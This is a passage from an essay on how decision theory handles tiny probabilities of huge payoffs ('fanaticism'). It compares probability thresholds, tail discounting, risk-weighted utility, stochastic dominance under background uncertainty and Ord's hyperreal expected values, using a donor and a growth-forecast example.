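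The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers another defence of ignoring tiny probabilities. He argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a practical rule has to allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson objects that the threshold set by this margin would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore probabilities below a threshold ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually every probability.

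Any fixed threshold also produces strange choices close to it. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. A threshold also doesn't prevent every objectionable gamble. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, someone who otherwise maximises expected value, with no upper limit on value, would still give up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough one.

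**Dividing an outcome.** The simplest version of the rule has a worse problem, because its result depends on how finely the forecaster divides the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and the explosive model's growth rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Treated as one outcome, explosive growth has a probability of 3%, so the forecaster keeps it. But if the forecaster divides the range into steps of 0.0005 percentage points, there are 40,000 outcomes, each with a probability of 0.75 in a million, and the rule removes the whole explosive model from the calculation. If growth can take any value in the range, each exact value has a probability of zero.

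Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with tail discounting, which ignores the tails of the distribution instead of individual outcomes. An outcome is in the upper tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the lower tail if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. People compare the expected values of what remains and use the tails only to break ties. This resembles a trimmed mean with a very small trim. The chance of at least 20% growth is 3% however finely the forecaster divides the outcomes, so the explosive model still counts, except for its fastest one-in-a-million cases.

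Tail discounting can still lead someone to change their mind in a predictable way. Suppose a ticket saves a billion lives if two independent events both happen, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. The combined chance is 1 in 4 million, so someone with a threshold of 1 in a million would give the ticket away to save one life. They know before giving it away that if the first event happens, the chance will rise to 1 in 2,000 and they would then give up many thousands of lives to get the ticket back.

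### Weighting by risk

In risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), people can count unlikely gains for less than their probability without ignoring them. If a gamble pays y with probability p and nothing otherwise, its value is

r(p)·u(y)

where u is utility and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. It rises from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which turns a 50% chance into a weight of 25%.

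With this function, and utility equal to the number of lives saved, the donor would reject both projects. The growth project is worth 0.0009 × 706, or 0.64 lives, and the long shot is worth about 0.00000002. Of the rules considered so far, this is the first that stops the trades from being worthwhile at the growth project's odds and payoff. It would also greatly reduce the explosive model's effect on a forecast. If there are more than two outcomes, the person starts from the worst one and adds each improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. In the three-model example this gives

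1.64 + 0.25² × (2.67 − 1.64) + 0.03² × (706 − 2.67) = 2.3

compared with a mean of 23.0. The explosive model supplies about 27% of it.

However, Beckstead and Thomas show that the theory does not avoid fanaticism. However small p is, r(p) is above zero, so a large enough payoff makes the gamble worthwhile. The donor rejects the growth project's 3% chance of saving 1,000 people, but would fund the project if it could save more than 1,111, and would fund the long shot, with its one-in-a-billion chance, if it could save more than 10^18. To prevent this, the donor could limit u, which brings back the ceiling, or set r to zero for small probabilities, which brings back the threshold.

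Russell points out that risk weighting, like quantile maximization, conflicts with the sure-thing principle, so people who use it can predictably regret their choices and may even prefer not to receive free information.

### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, starts from a much weaker rule, which forbids an option only if another one stochastically dominates it. At first this seems to allow almost anything. The certain rescue has a better chance of saving at least one person, and the growth project has a better chance of saving at least 700, so neither dominates the other and the donor may choose either.

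The rule becomes stricter if the donor cares about the total amount of good in the world and does not know how much there already is, which Tarsney calls background uncertainty. For any target number of good lives, saving one life makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls one life short. The growth project makes the difference if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by anything up to 706 lives. If those shortfalls are about equally likely, the project is 706 × 3%, or about 21 times, as likely to make the difference. If it is more likely to do so for every target, it dominates the certain rescue and the donor has to fund it.

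The hardest targets for the growth project are the very low ones, which the world would miss only if the background turned out terribly. Since the project fails 97% of the time, it can remove at most 3% of the chance of missing such a target. Saving one life for certain also removes a share of that chance, which depends on the shape of the background uncertainty. For a Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves placed back to back, the share is about 1/b, where b is the distribution's scale. The growth project therefore dominates if b is above about 33 lives. More generally, Wilkinson states, based on Tarsney's theorem, that a scale of v/ε is enough for a chance ε of a sufficiently large payoff to dominate a certain gain of v.

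| Scale of background uncertainty | Growth project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lives | Optional | Optional |
| 1 million lives | Compulsory | Optional |
| 10 billion lives | Compulsory | Compulsory |

In the middle row, saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching a target near the centre of the distribution by about 5 in 10 million. The long shot can't raise it by more than one in a billion, even if its payoff is a trillion times as large. So for a given amount of background uncertainty, some chances are too small to make a long shot compulsory, whatever its payoff. With a scale of 10 billion lives, the limit is about 1 in 10 billion for a donor who would forgo saving one life for certain, and about 1 in 10 million for a donor who would forgo saving a thousand.

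The rule therefore distinguishes ordinary gambles from extreme ones without an arbitrary threshold, but it needs an estimate of the background uncertainty. Someone who counts every life in the universe may be uncertain by far more than 10 billion lives, and would then have to fund the long shot. The shape of the uncertainty also matters. If it follows a bell curve, even the growth project is optional, however wide the curve is, because far enough into the lower tail, one certain life reduces the chance of missing the target by more than 3%.

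Some people will also find the rule too permissive. It allows a donor who is sure about the background to choose one certain rescue over a 99% chance of saving a million people. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because the rule ranks extreme gambles as neither better nor worse than safe options, so a donor is still free to fund them.

Wilkinson also objects to rejecting fanaticism while accepting stochastic dominance. Suppose historians could find out exactly how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley, and this was the only background uncertainty. The growth project would be optional whatever they found, but it is required until they do the research. Wilkinson thinks it is absurd to judge an option better when you already know you would stop thinking so after learning more.

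Russell shows that fanatics have the same problem. A fanatic values each of two independent lotteries like W above any finite number of lives. The result of a lottery is always finite, so after learning the result of one, the fanatic would always prefer a ticket for the other. But before the draw the two tickets are equally good. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance, and thinks people should never make judgements they know they would reverse on learning more, has to reject fanaticism.

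### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson prefers to accept fanaticism, because each way of avoiding it seems to have worse consequences. A fanatical donor would fund both the growth project and the long shot, and would accept all 197 trades.

Even someone who finds a ceiling more plausible may have trouble avoiding fanaticism. Suppose a donor is 99% sure that value has a ceiling of 1 million lives, but gives a 1% probability to the view that it has none. If they average the two scales by probability, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 100 billion lives is worth about as much as one certain rescue, and a larger payoff would make the gamble worth more. The less likely view largely determines the average, as it did with uncertainty about gamma. Beckstead and Thomas prove that this happens whenever people maximise expected utility across moral theories and give any probability to a reckless one.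 The donor could instead follow whichever theory they think most likely, but that rule would ignore a competing theory even if its probability were 49%.

That result could equally be a reason not to average moral theories, because fanaticism has serious problems of its own, besides the trouble with lotteries like W. If an infinite amount of value is possible, fanatics should prefer any chance of it to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Fanatics would keep looking, even as each failure made them more certain that the search was hopeless. Beckstead and Thomas think fanaticism might change today's policies less than this suggests, since a flourishing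 civilisation would also be best placed to find infinite value. But it would change the reasons for those policies. The main reason not to smoke, for example, would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, rejects the demand for a single rule that works everywhere. Schwitzgebel thinks people can use decision theory where it helps and abandon it when it leads to paradox, without being irrational. An analyst who takes this view could still calculate expected values for a 3% model. But it is hard to decide when to stop using decision theory, because the trades lead from ordinary gambles to absurd ones in small steps.

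### Comparing infinite expectations

If a fanatic accepts a growth model with a blow-up date, two safety measures can both have infinite expected value, and ordinary arithmetic can't show which is better. Ord (2025) proposes in *Evaluating the Infinite* to solve this with the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones. The basic infinite number, ω, corresponds to the endless list 1, 2, 3, …, which gives the running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so that sum equals ω. The running totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are 2, 4, 6, …, so that sum equals 2ω, which is twice as large.

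The earlier forecast with an uncertain blow-up date had an infinite mean at year 50. Ord suggests calculating an expected value by adding up the outcomes from worst to best. If we leave out the fastest 1/N of starting growth rates and add up the rest without rescaling their probabilities, we get 4N − 4 times today's output. Under Ord's rule for sums that run up to a point of infinity, we stop at a probability of 1 − 1/ω and get a mean of 4ω − 4.

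With this method, the model's weight matters again. At a weight of 3%, the model contributes about 0.12ω to the mean, and halving the weight halves the contribution. Measure C, which reduces the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, is twice as valuable as measure A, which reduces it by one. Ord therefore argues against adopting a ceiling on value merely to get rid of infinite expectations.

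The exact numbers are harder to defend. For the hyperbolic curve that starts at 3% growth and blows up after 67 years, Ord's method calculates total output by stopping the sum 1/ω of a year before the blow-up. The total is about 4,444ω times today's annual output. Stopping 1/ω of a month before the blow-up would make it 12 times as large. An economy that starts at 4% growth is ahead until it blows up after 50 years, but its total is smaller, at about 2,500ω. Ord acknowledges that there is no principled reason yet for stopping at exactly 1/ω.

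The method also requires the amounts it sums to be finite. If the forecast date is later than the blow-up date, output is already infinite, and Ord's theory does not yet assign a value to a single infinite outcome. A forecaster who uses Roodman's model for 2050 would still need to cap output.

The method also does not prevent fanaticism, as Ord accepts. At a weight of 1 in a trillion, the year-50 model still contributes about 0.000000000004ω to the mean, which is more than any finite amount. Ord's best guess is that the solution is to limit what morality can demand of people, not to change the value of the options. On this view, giving up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an infinite one might be better, and praiseworthy, but people would not always be required to do it.
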